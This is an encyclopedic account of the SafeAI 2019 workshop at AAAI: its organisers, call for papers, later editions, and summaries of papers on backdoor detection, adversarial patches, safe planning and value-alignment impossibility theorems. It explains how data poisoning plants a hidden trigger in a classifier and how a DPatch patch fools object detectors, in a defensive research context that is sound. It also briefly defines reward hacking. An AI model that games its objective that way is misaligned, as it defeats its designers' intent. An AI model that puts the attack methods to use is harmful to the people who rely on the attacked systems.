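# SafeAI 2019: the first AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

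## The workshop, its aims and its programme

The AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019 (SafeAI 2019) was a one-day meeting held in Honolulu, Hawaii, on 27 January 2019, as part of the Thirty-Third AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-19). It was the first of a series that ran at the conference until 2023. It covered AI safety broadly, from preventing driverless cars from hitting people to the goals of future systems with general intelligence. Engineers, machine learning researchers and people concerned with long-term risk had tended to work on such problems separately, and the organisers wanted to bring them together. The workshop's 22 papers make up volume 2301 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings.

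### AAAI, its workshops and CEUR-WS

AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a scientific society that holds one of the field's leading annual conferences. According to *AAAI 2025*, a page on the conference-recording site Underline, the conference series aims to promote AI research and exchange across the whole discipline. At the main conference, authors compete for places in AAAI's proceedings. Workshops are smaller, and AAAI's call for workshop proposals for the 2025 conference describes them as an informal setting for researchers, developers and users. The call recommends workshops for exploring new approaches and for connecting AI with other fields, and excludes topics that already have regular meetings.

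AAAI-19 had 16 workshops. AAAI generally limited them to between 25 and 65 participants, though SafeAI was open to anyone who registered. Two of the other workshops covered related topics: one dealt with attacks on machine learning systems as a cyber security problem, the other with testing and quality control for software that contains machine learning. SafeAI's call for papers covered much of the same technical material, but also included ethics and long-term risk, which the other two calls left out.

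The SafeAI proceedings were published on CEUR-WS, a free online outlet for computer science workshops. CEUR-WS does not review papers itself, so a paper's standing depends on the workshop's reviewers. AAAI's rules for 2025 leave workshop organisers to find their own publisher, and practice already varied in 2019, when the cyber security workshop put its papers on a preprint server. According to CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), José Hernández-Orallo, one of the organisers, submitted the SafeAI volume on 2 January. It went online on 20 January, a week before the meeting in Honolulu, so the papers do not include the discussion there.

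### Four terms

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a system has a stated property, for instance that a controller never commands a speed above some limit. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety for a stated use; an aviation authority wants it before certifying an aircraft. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or ought to want, which may differ from the goal its designers wrote down.

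Researchers did not all use these terms in the same way in 2019. A few months after SafeAI, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, hosted a comparable workshop called SafeML. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) divides the field into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness and assurance. Value alignment came up in a talk on specification, and the report lists verification under robustness. Assurance covers interpretability, monitoring, privacy and the ability to interrupt a system. SafeML's organisers defined it as "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation". A safety engineer would call much of that "operation" and keep "assurance" for the documented case that the system is safe enough to use, a sense that suits the SafeAI papers better.

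### The organisers

Five people organised the workshop and edited its proceedings. Huáscar Espinoza, of the French public research institute for digital systems CEA LIST, had a background in engineering and certifying safety-critical systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, worked on extreme and long-term risks from technology. Xiaowei Huang, of the University of Liverpool, was known for methods of verifying neural networks. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, studied how to measure the abilities of AI systems and how general those abilities are. Mauricio Castillo-Effen worked on autonomous systems at Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories.

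Most of the organisers shared a background in AI safety engineering, which applies safety-critical methods (requirements, hazard analysis, testing, certification) to systems that contain AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's background was the furthest from this, and he brought in Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity as a whole, as a co-organiser. In October 2018, Gleirscher (2018), in *CfP*, forwarded the call for papers from the high-integrity systems group at the University of York to a mailing list for system safety specialists, who might not read announcements from an AI conference.

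### The call for papers

SafeAI's organisers open their call by claiming that safety in AI should be a design principle, not an option. To an engineer, this means that safety shapes a system from its first requirements onwards, whereas an optional feature could be added later or dropped to save money. The organisers add that levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of legal liability vary, so designers face trade-offs with no single correct answer. In their view, analysing these choices well requires treating technical and ethical considerations as parts of the same engineering problem.

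They wanted to close several other gaps too: between systems built for one application and more general ones that might bring unanticipated risks, between short-term and long-term issues, between operations and policy, and between industry and universities. Eight questions gave the programme some shape:

1. How good are existing methods for making AI and machine learning safe, and where are the gaps?
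2. How can engineers build AI software architectures that people can trust?
3. How can AI systems come closer to ethical standards?
4. What does safety engineering have to take into account when people and machines interact?
5. What relevant experience does industry have?
6. How can one describe or evaluate AI systems by their potential risks and vulnerabilities?
7. How can the field arrive at solid technical visions and new paradigms?
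8. How do a system's capability and generality, and trade-offs with performance, affect its safety?

A list of 18 topics followed these. Some are standard in safety engineering: certification, runtime monitoring (checking a system's behaviour while it operates), liability, and experience from cars, health care or critical infrastructure. Others come from research on advanced AI. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. Distributional shift, the change between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use, concerns both safety engineers and researchers on advanced AI.

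The organisers intended this breadth, but they set no shared benchmark or common problem, so the papers are hard to compare. The topic list included reward hacking, scalable oversight and catastrophic forgetting (a network's loss of old abilities as it learns new ones). None of the 22 titles mentions any of these topics, while four concern road vehicles.

### Review and programme

Authors could submit a short position paper of two to four pages, a full technical paper of six to eight pages, or a proposal for a technical talk with an abstract of up to one page. The deadline was 5 November 2018. Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. Reviewing was single-blind, meaning that only the reviewers' names were hidden, though authors could remove their own names too. AAAI normally uses double-blind review, which hides names on both sides and can reduce the influence of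 reputation on the verdict.

The workshop received 33 submissions and accepted 12 papers, plus 10 short papers for posters, according to Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019) in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*. They give an acceptance rate of 39 percent, but 12 out of 33 is 36 percent. The dblp bibliography's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists 12 session papers, 9 posters and 1 invited paper, for a total of 22 in the published volume. The organisers may have counted the invited paper as accepted, since 13 out of 33 is 39 percent. On any of these counts, about two-thirds of the submissions reached the proceedings, so selection was fairly mild.

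The 12 session papers fell into five thematic sessions:

| Session | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Planning and Operation of Autonomous Systems | 3 | Side effects of planning with simplified models; robot motion near people; interrupting a learning agent safely |
| New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety | 2 | A scheme for alignment from end to end; biological simulation and neuropsychology |
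| Safety in Automated Driving | 2 | The conditions and events a self-driving car must handle; crash prediction |
| Safety-Related AI Requirements and Characteristics | 2 | Requirements for machine learning; a survey of characteristics that matter for safety |
| Adversarial Machine Learning | 3 | Backdoor detection; an attack on object detectors; attacks and accountability |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Presenters gave short pitches and then joined a panel to discuss their papers and the session's common themes, with comments from appointed discussants. The nine posters covered an even wider range of topics, including international standards, a comparison of published AI principles, encrypted computation and addictive behaviour in learning agents.

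A keynote opened each half of the day. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, spoke in the morning on its Assured Autonomy programme, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova spoke in the afternoon on "ethically bounded" AI. The programme included three other invited talks. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed impossibility theorems in value alignment. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, spoke on adversarial robustness, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London presented a way to verify systems in which a neural network controls an agent. Only Eckersley's talk has a paper in the proceedings.

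The best paper award went to Bryant Chen and seven co-authors, a team from IBM Research, for a method of detecting backdoors in neural networks, as CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) announced four days after the meeting. CSER also lists the other four candidates:

- Eckersley's invited paper on value alignment
- Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore on requirements assurance in machine learning
- Shih-Yun Lo, Shani Alkoby and Peter Stone on robot motion planning in human workspaces
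- Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh on safety-relevant characteristics of AI systems

Two of the workshop's organisers were among the last paper's authors. The five candidates represent the programme well, with two technical methods, a theoretical argument, engineering guidance and a survey.

### Later editions, and safety at AAAI after 2023

Within seven months, SafeAI had a two-day sister workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), AAAI's international counterpart. *The IJCAI-19 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AI Safety 2019)* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the workshop, which took place in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. Four of the five SafeAI organisers, all but Castillo-Effen, helped run it.

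SafeAI returned to AAAI in New York on 7 February 2020. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) shows that the organising team had grown to eight: the original five, plus Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and John McDermid of the University of York, a senior figure in safety engineering. The 2022 edition was held online over two days. In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) used their opening remarks to ask for constructive criticism and acknowledge a drawback of mixing so many perspectives: it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", since each had most likely missed something that mattered to somebody else in the audience.

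The fifth edition met in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, report 48 submissions, of which the committee accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. Submissions had grown by nearly half since 2019, and the overall acceptance rate was slightly lower, at 58 percent. Backdoors and adversarial attacks were still prominent, and a panel with Stuart Russell of Berkeley discussed general intelligence and alignment. The eight questions were the same as in 2019 except for small wording changes ("trustable" had become "trustworthy").

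That seems to have been the last SafeAI at AAAI. It does not appear in the list of 2024 workshops by Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues, or in AAAI's published schedule for 2025. The sister series continued. In *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an edition in Jeju, South Korea, in August 2024, with Espinoza, Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Castillo-Effen still among the organisers. It was small, with 11 submissions and 8 accepted papers. The list of questions had grown to eleven, including one on how to safeguard generative AI and large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. One keynote covered aviation rules for machine learning and a worked example of certification.

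AAAI meanwhile gave safety a place in its main conference. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published the announcement of a special track on safe, robust and responsible AI for 2024. A special track on AI alignment followed in 2025, with its own issue of the AAAI proceedings, and returned in 2026. In the call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) says it wants alignment problems treated as fundamental research, "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The topics include scalable oversight, robustness and value alignment, which SafeAI also covered, and superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass human abilities. The list omits certification and industrial experience. AAAI's main programme has thus taken up the alignment half of SafeAI's 2019 agenda more than the engineering half.

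AAAI's recent workshops have covered separately the topics that SafeAI tried to cover together. The 2025 programme had separate meetings on AI governance, on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, and on preparing for a world with superintelligence. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference* (Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues) describes a governance workshop with more than 120 participants and a first workshop on formal methods for AI, which drew over 55 people at its peak. Slavkovik (2025), in *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP*, invited papers for a third meeting, on machine ethics. A*STAR's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?*, held in Singapore on 27 January 2026, was probably the closest in theme to SafeAI 2019. The one-day meeting covered the alignment, robustness and verifiability of autonomous LLM agents.

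## Experiments on attacks, planning and driving

Several of the SafeAI 2019 papers tested a method on data or in simulation. Some dealt with attacks that tamper with a model's training data or with what its camera captures. Others dealt with robots and vehicles whose plans don't account for things such as an unlikely event or a pedestrian's reaction.

### Backdoors and activation clustering

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model still does well on them. The workshop's best paper, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of Michigan, shows how to find the poisoned examples and repair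 the model.

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some of the training examples and their labels but cannot change the training process or the finished model. The attacker could be a dishonest crowdworker or data curator, or anyone who has compromised a source of data. The attacker takes examples of one class (the source), adds a trigger and labels them as another class (the target). If the attack works, the model assigns any source input with the trigger to the target class and classifies all other inputs normally. In the paper's running example, a street sign classifier classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

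Earlier defences against backdoors needed a set of examples that the defender knew to be clean. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the set had 10,000 to 60,000 images. Chen and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't need such a set, since many organisations have no way of getting one.

Their idea is that a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign get the same label for different reasons. The network recognises the genuine sign by the features of speed limit signs, and the poisoned one by the features of stop signs plus the sticker. This difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units compute for each input. Activation clustering looks for it in six steps:

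1. Train the network on the untrusted data as usual.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. On MNIST, using this layer alone worked better than including earlier ones.
3. Split the recorded activations by label, so that everything labelled "speed limit" is together.
4. Compress each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique. Distances between points tell one little when each point has thousands of coordinates. Compressing to 6 or 14 numbers gave about the same results.
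5. Divide each label's examples into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.
6. Decide which cluster, if either, is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because 2-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues get the best results with a test they call exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let *l* be the number of examples that the new model gives their original label, and *p* the number it puts in the most common other class. If *l*/*p* is above a threshold, by default 1, the defender treats the cluster as clean. If it is below the threshold, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the class counted in *p* is probably the source of the poisoned examples.

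Take the digit 0 on MNIST, when 15 percent of the images labelled 0 are really 9s with the trigger. The new model classified 90 percent of the removed cluster as the source digit and only 1 percent as 0, so *l*/*p* was about 0.01. With clean data, it classified 96 percent of the removed cluster as 0, and the score was 15.18. (These last two figures do not quite fit together, since 96 percent would imply a score above 20, but either is far above 1.)

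Retraining is expensive, so Chen and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters: a poisoned class should split unevenly, with the poison in the smaller part, and a clean class more or less in half. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data and should be higher when there is poison. They compared all the tests on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews:

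| Test | Digit 0, poisoned | Digit 0, clean | All ten classes, poisoned | All ten classes, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score *l*/*p* | 0.01 | 15.18 | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of data in the smaller cluster | 15% | 47% | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only reclassification separates poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin. Cluster size depends on how much data the attacker has poisoned, and the poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, nearly the same as the clean 4s at 30 to 70. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. The warning signs score 0.09 in the table whether poisoned or clean, although Chen and colleagues write that a class consistently scored higher when poisoned.

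With 10 percent of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.61 percent for clustering the raw images. The F1 scores, which penalise both missed poisoned images and false alarms, were 99.96 and 15.80 respectively. Clustering raw images worked better when a third of the data was poisoned, reaching 90.8 percent accuracy, but it was still much less accurate.

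Accuracy was 100 percent on LISA, a set of traffic signs taken from video shot in a moving car, whether 15 or 33 percent of the class was poisoned. With 10 percent or less poisoned, Chen and colleagues could not insert the backdoor into the network. Accuracy was also 100 percent on film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, where the trigger was a signature at the end of a positive review that the attacker labelled "negative".

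Chen and colleagues tested whether the method would mistake natural variety within a class for poison. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9 percent. They explain that a network doesn't need to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8 if both have the same label. It does need to distinguish the source class from the target class, because otherwise it would fail on ordinary inputs and the attack would be obvious.

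To repair a model, the defender gives the poisoned examples their correct labels and continues training. On an MNIST model with 33 percent poison, this cut the error rate for each digit from 31–35 percent to 0–1.6 percent. It took 14 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. The 14 epochs were also shorter, because they covered only the repaired examples instead of the full dataset.

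The experiments produced excellent results, but on easy problems. The MNIST network had four layers, the traffic sign images were 32 by 32 pixels in five classes, and Chen and colleagues call the text experiment an initial exploration. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models trained on text from the web.

Chen and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. They argue that such an attacker would face an unusually hard task because they would have no control over the network's design or training. They see "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" but say the question needs more work. Poisoned and clean data separated in the attacks they tried, but there is no proof that this must happen.

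The method also requires the training data. Chen and colleagues include people who download a ready-made model among those at risk, but these users often have only the model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a defence for this case that needs the trained model and some correctly labelled examples. For each label, it computes the smallest change that would make the model give that label to every input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, it probably has a backdoor, and the change approximates the trigger. Wang and colleagues considered looking for anomalies in a network's internal states, as activation clustering does, but thought it would be difficult to find a rule that held across networks. The tests of activation clustering covered three small networks, which is not enough to refute this.

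IBM released activation clustering as part of its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so other researchers can try it on their own models.

### An adversarial patch for object detectors

An attacker with no access to the training data can still manipulate a trained model's input, for example with an adversarial patch, a small image that misleads a vision system when it appears in the scene. In 2017 researchers at Google made a patch that caused image classifiers to label images as a toaster. It failed against object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, examines about 20,000 candidate regions per image, far more than a patch designed for a classifier can affect.

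In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a patch specifically to attack object detectors. They placed a small square of random pixels in each image, usually in the top left corner, and adjusted it over as many as 200,000 rounds of training until the detector identified the patch as the only object in the scene. The attack worked because the regions that the detector selected for classification, which were otherwise spread across the image, gathered around the patch.

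Liu and colleagues measured the effect using Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object. They used mean average precision (mAP), which rates from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds and labels objects. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN scored 75.10 and YOLO, a faster detector of a different design, scored 65.70. A 20-by-20-pixel patch that Faster R-CNN classified as a television reduced its score to 0.98, and a similar patch reduced YOLO's score to 1.85.

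The patches also worked on detectors they had not been trained on, which matters because an attacker rarely knows what system a target uses. A patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's score to 1.72. One trained on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's score to 0.02, lower than the patch trained on YOLO did. Patches trained on COCO, another collection of photographs, were weaker and left scores of 28.00 and 24.34.

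Liu and colleagues write that patches designed to disable the detector without imitating a particular object reduced mAP to 0 on both systems, but their table gives 2.90 for Faster R-CNN, and the scores for individual classes on YOLO average about 3.4. These discrepancies hardly affect the conclusion. The choice of object to imitate made a much bigger difference. Against Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch left a score of 0.38 and a "boat" patch 33.50. Position barely mattered, with scores of 25.14 for a "bike" patch in a fixed place and 25.51 for one that moved.

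Liu and colleagues call the patch "very practical" for real-world attacks, but they tested it only on digital images. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that DPatch also never limits the patch's colours to the range an image can contain, so the patches do not correspond to real pictures. DPatch is therefore good evidence of a weak point in the design of detectors, but poor evidence of how a printed sticker would affect a car.

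Three of the DPatch authors also contributed to *Bamboo*, a poster on defending against adversarial attacks by adding altered copies of examples to the training data. Ian Goodfellow's invited talk, which CSER lists as "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety", was on the same broad subject. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued for dynamic defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) at the SafeML workshop a few months later, though he may have argued something different in Honolulu.

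### Planning with simplified models

Systems can also run into problems without an attacker. A robot planning its route has to consider what might happen after each action, and a large problem has too many possibilities to work through. Planners therefore often use a reduced model, which ignores some outcomes. If an ignored outcome occurs, the robot must stop and make a new plan.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that replanning is unsafe in some states. In their example, a robot on a pavement has a 10 percent chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2 percent chance when it moves slowly. If its model leaves out sliding, it may have to work out a new route in traffic. They define a negative side effect as a state that can really occur, that a person has marked as unsafe for replanning,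 and that the reduced model leaves out. This is narrower than the usual sense of the term in AI safety, which covers any unwanted effect of pursuing a goal that captures only part of what matters.

The remedy is to mix detailed and simple models. The planner first uses 30 small samples of the problem to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a risky one. It considers every outcome of each action where the estimate is 25 percent or more, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The states that lead to danger need the detailed model because the robot can't prepare once it is in the street.

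Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this with two simpler planners, one that always considers the single most likely outcome and one that always considers two. They used three test problems and averaged the results over 100 trials:

- In the first problem, an electric car decides when to charge and when to sell power back to the grid, using data from a university campus. The one-outcome planner met between 12 and 20 unplanned risky states on average, the two-outcome planner between 7 and 12, and the mixed planner none.
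- In the second, a boat sails in changing wind. The mixed planner did best on all six versions. On one of them it averaged 0.12 risky states, against 50.09 and 14.82.
- In the third, a car drives round a racetrack on which it may slip. The mixed planner did best overall, but the two-outcome planner beat it on two of the six tracks, in one case by 11.58 to 17.00.

The mixed planner's routes cost between 0.3 and 17 percent more than the best possible ones, while the one-outcome planner's routes cost up to 88 percent more. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein say that these gains do not significantly affect planning time. That is fair for sailing and racing, where the mixed planner saved at least 72 percent of the full model's planning time. On the charging problem, the safer mixed planner saved less time than the one-outcome planner, 21 to 46 percent compared with 31 to 56 percent.

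The method relies on someone describing in advance which states are risky. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave automatic identification of these states to future work, and that may be the harder problem for a robot in an unfamiliar place.

### Robots among pedestrians

People are difficult to plan around because they react to the robot. A planner that treats them as moving obstacles has to keep changing its route, which makes the robot's motion look erratic. If it plans for the worst-case movement of every person, it may find no safe route and leave the robot standing still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

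In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone treat the encounter as a stochastic game, a mathematical model in which several agents act at the same time and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Their planner divides the approach to a possible collision into one-second periods. For every period except the last, it uses the person's expected behaviour. For the last, when a collision could actually happen, it assumes the worst. In symbols, the robot chooses its actions to maximise

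E[*r*₀ + … + *r*ₜ₋₁] + min *Q*ₜ

where *r* is the reward in each period, *t* is the last period, *Q*ₜ is the value of that period to the robot, and the minimum is over everything the person might do in it. Lo and colleagues describe this as planning carefully "only when it matters".

Lo and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with one robot and one pedestrian on crossing paths. They used 100 starting positions, from which the two were due to reach the crossing point within 0.8 seconds of each other. The planner always assumed that the pedestrian was cooperative and would let whoever arrived first go first. They also tested it with cautious pedestrians, who always yield, and aggressive ones, who never do. They had seen both kinds of behaviour when they put a real robot in a public space. Including these pedestrians is sensible, because a simulation in which people always behave as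 the planner assumes would miss its mistakes.

The robot did not collide with any type of pedestrian, but aggressive pedestrians made it slow down more often than it had planned, and its journeys took longer. Lo and colleagues count a collision only when the robot comes within 0.6 metres of a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. They exclude slower contact because they assume that people can easily avoid a slow robot, though a small child or someone with poor sight might not be able to.

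The guarantee holds only if the planner's model covers everything a person might do, and Lo and colleagues accept that this needs testing among real people. They leave out anyone who blocks the robot on purpose. They say a collision could happen if a curious pedestrian keeps walking quickly towards a robot that has passed in front and slowed down.

### Other work on driving, encryption and learning agents

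In *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network*, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues (2019) proposed monitoring a self-driving car by predicting crashes. The design is clearest in their follow-up, *An Evaluation of "Crash Prediction Networks" (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, where several neural networks, each using different sensor data, jointly judge whether the car is heading for a catastrophe and whether to trigger an intervention. The follow-up won the best paper award at SafeAI 2021.

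Cserna and colleagues presented a poster on safe temporal planning for urban driving. AutoMPC, by Li, Lin and Gong, lets connected vehicles coordinate their movements through multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique for calculating a joint result without sharing the private data behind it. Park and colleagues applied fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, to support vector machines, an established classification method.

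Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir examined how addictive behaviour can emerge in agents that learn from rewards. Riedl and Harrison proposed using a simulated environment, an approach called virtualisation, to let people interrupt an autonomous system safely.

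## Proofs and conceptual arguments about values and verification

The planners and defences that researchers tested for SafeAI 2019 all relied on someone having settled what counts as a bad outcome, such as a collision or a wrong label. Peter Eckersley's invited paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is about decisions where people can't settle this. He argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function, or utility function, in the strict sense of a rule that ranks every possible outcome against every other and that the system tries to maximise.

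Eckersley is concerned with systems that weigh lives as part of their ordinary work, such as autonomous weapons, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant, and tools that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. He isn't thinking of the "trolley problem", in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit, because he expects that cars will very rarely foresee such a choice without having had a chance to avoid it. Public bodies such as Britain's National Health Service already weigh lives with a single number, the quality-adjusted life year, which values each year of life saved according to its quality. Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems apply to this measure and to any AI system that implements it.

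### Arrhenius's four conditions

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. Derek Parfit published an early paradox of this kind in 1984, and Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved a series of impossibility theorems. The simplest one in Eckersley's paper has four conditions:

- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
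- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low level of welfare. For any population at the high level, there is a larger population at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
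- **Dominance Addition.** Making the existing people better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

Each condition seems modest, but no complete ranking can meet all four. To see why, suppose that a welfare level of 100 is very high and that lives at levels 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | A million people at 100 |
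| B | The same million at 101, plus a much larger group at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by Dominance Addition. C is at least as good as B by Inequality Aversion if the added group is large enough. D is better than C by Egalitarian Dominance, so D is also better than A. But if A is the population that the Quality Condition guarantees, A is at least as good as D. These comparisons form a cycle, and Eckersley calls this kind of result a cyclic impossibility theorem.

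One way out is to give up Quality. That means accepting what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

### Five responses

Eckersley considers five ways a designer could respond. The easiest is to say that today's systems are too minor for the problem to matter. He answers that bureaucracies and decision-support tools already face the same tensions, and that even small decisions can violate principles people want respected.

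Having the system learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help if it ends up with a complete ranking, since no complete ranking meets all four conditions. The people giving the feedback will also reproduce the conflict when they choose between pairs of outcomes.

Eckersley identifies the aims behind the conflict as total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. Trading them off against each other is also difficult, because with a fixed exchange rate one aim can swamp another. For example, a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make average wellbeing irrelevant if technology allowed a far larger population. More elaborate schemes, including a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote, run into versions of the same problem.

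The remaining options are to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions or to build uncertainty into the objective. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible, for now, to write one of the conclusions into a system, because the ethics is so uncertain and there is no political consensus. He therefore prefers uncertain objectives, and he proves a lower bound on the uncertainty in two kinds of them.

### The two theorems

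The simpler kind is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared rather than ranking them as equally good. It represents someone with conflicting aims that they cannot trade off against each other.

Eckersley proves that a partial order must leave at least two of the constraints in a cycle uncertain. Suppose a system left only one pair uncompared, say A and D. It would still rank B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D better than C. Because rankings are transitive, it would also rank D better than A, which contradicts the assumption that A and D are uncompared. The same argument works for any other single pair.

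Leaving two comparisons undecided can be enough to satisfy the theorem. A system could rank population B at least as high as A, and D above C, without ranking A and B against C and D. Arrhenius had considered reading his paradoxes this way, but with much more uncertainty than the theorem requires.

The other kind of uncertain objective is a probability distribution over complete rankings. The system might be 70 percent sure, for example, that one outcome is better than another. A cycle of *n* + 1 constraints requires *x*₀ to be better than *x*₁, *x*₁ better than *x*₂, and so on up to *x*ₙ, which must be better than *x*₀. Eckersley proves that at least one of these constraints is violated with probability 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

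Suppose that each constraint except the last has a probability of violation of at most *v*. There are *n* of them, so the probability that any of them fails is at most *nv*. If none fails, *x*₀ ranks above *xₙ*, which violates the last constraint. The last constraint therefore has a probability of violation of at least 1 − *nv*. Reducing *v* raises this figure, so the worst of the probabilities is lowest when the two are equal:

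*v* = 1 − *nv*, which gives *v* = 1/(*n* + 1)

A shorter argument gives the same result. Every complete ranking violates at least one constraint in the cycle, so the *n* + 1 probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/(*n* + 1).

No better bound is possible. With three outcomes, the constraints might be that *a* is better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. A system could give a probability of one third to each of three rankings:

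| Ranking, best first | *a* better than *b* | *b* better than *c* | *c* better than *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | holds | holds | violated |
| *bca* | violated | holds | holds |
| *cab* | holds | violated | holds |

Each constraint fails in exactly one ranking, so each has a one-third probability of being violated, the minimum for a cycle of three. For Arrhenius's four conditions, the minimum is one quarter. Longer cycles allow a lower probability for each constraint, so with ten constraints, a system could be 90 percent sure of every one.

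### Testing the argument

Eckersley's general statement mistakenly writes every constraint as "at least as good as". A cycle of such constraints is consistent if all the outcomes are equally good, so a contradiction requires at least one "better than" constraint. Egalitarian Dominance has this form, so the result about populations still holds. Both uncertainty theorems also hold with this correction, because even a ranking with ties violates at least one constraint when one of them is strict.

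The wording of Dominance Addition matters more. It requires only that B is not worse than A, so a system that doesn't compare the two satisfies it. Such a system could rank B, C and D as before and leave A uncompared with all of them. The cycle would then be missing two links, as the theorem requires, but the system would fail only the Quality Condition.

Quality is unmet because it requires A to be at least as good as D, and "no verdict" does not establish that. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction". Someone who firmly believes all four conditions still gets no ranking that meets them, but they do get a system that never asserts the opposite of what they believe.

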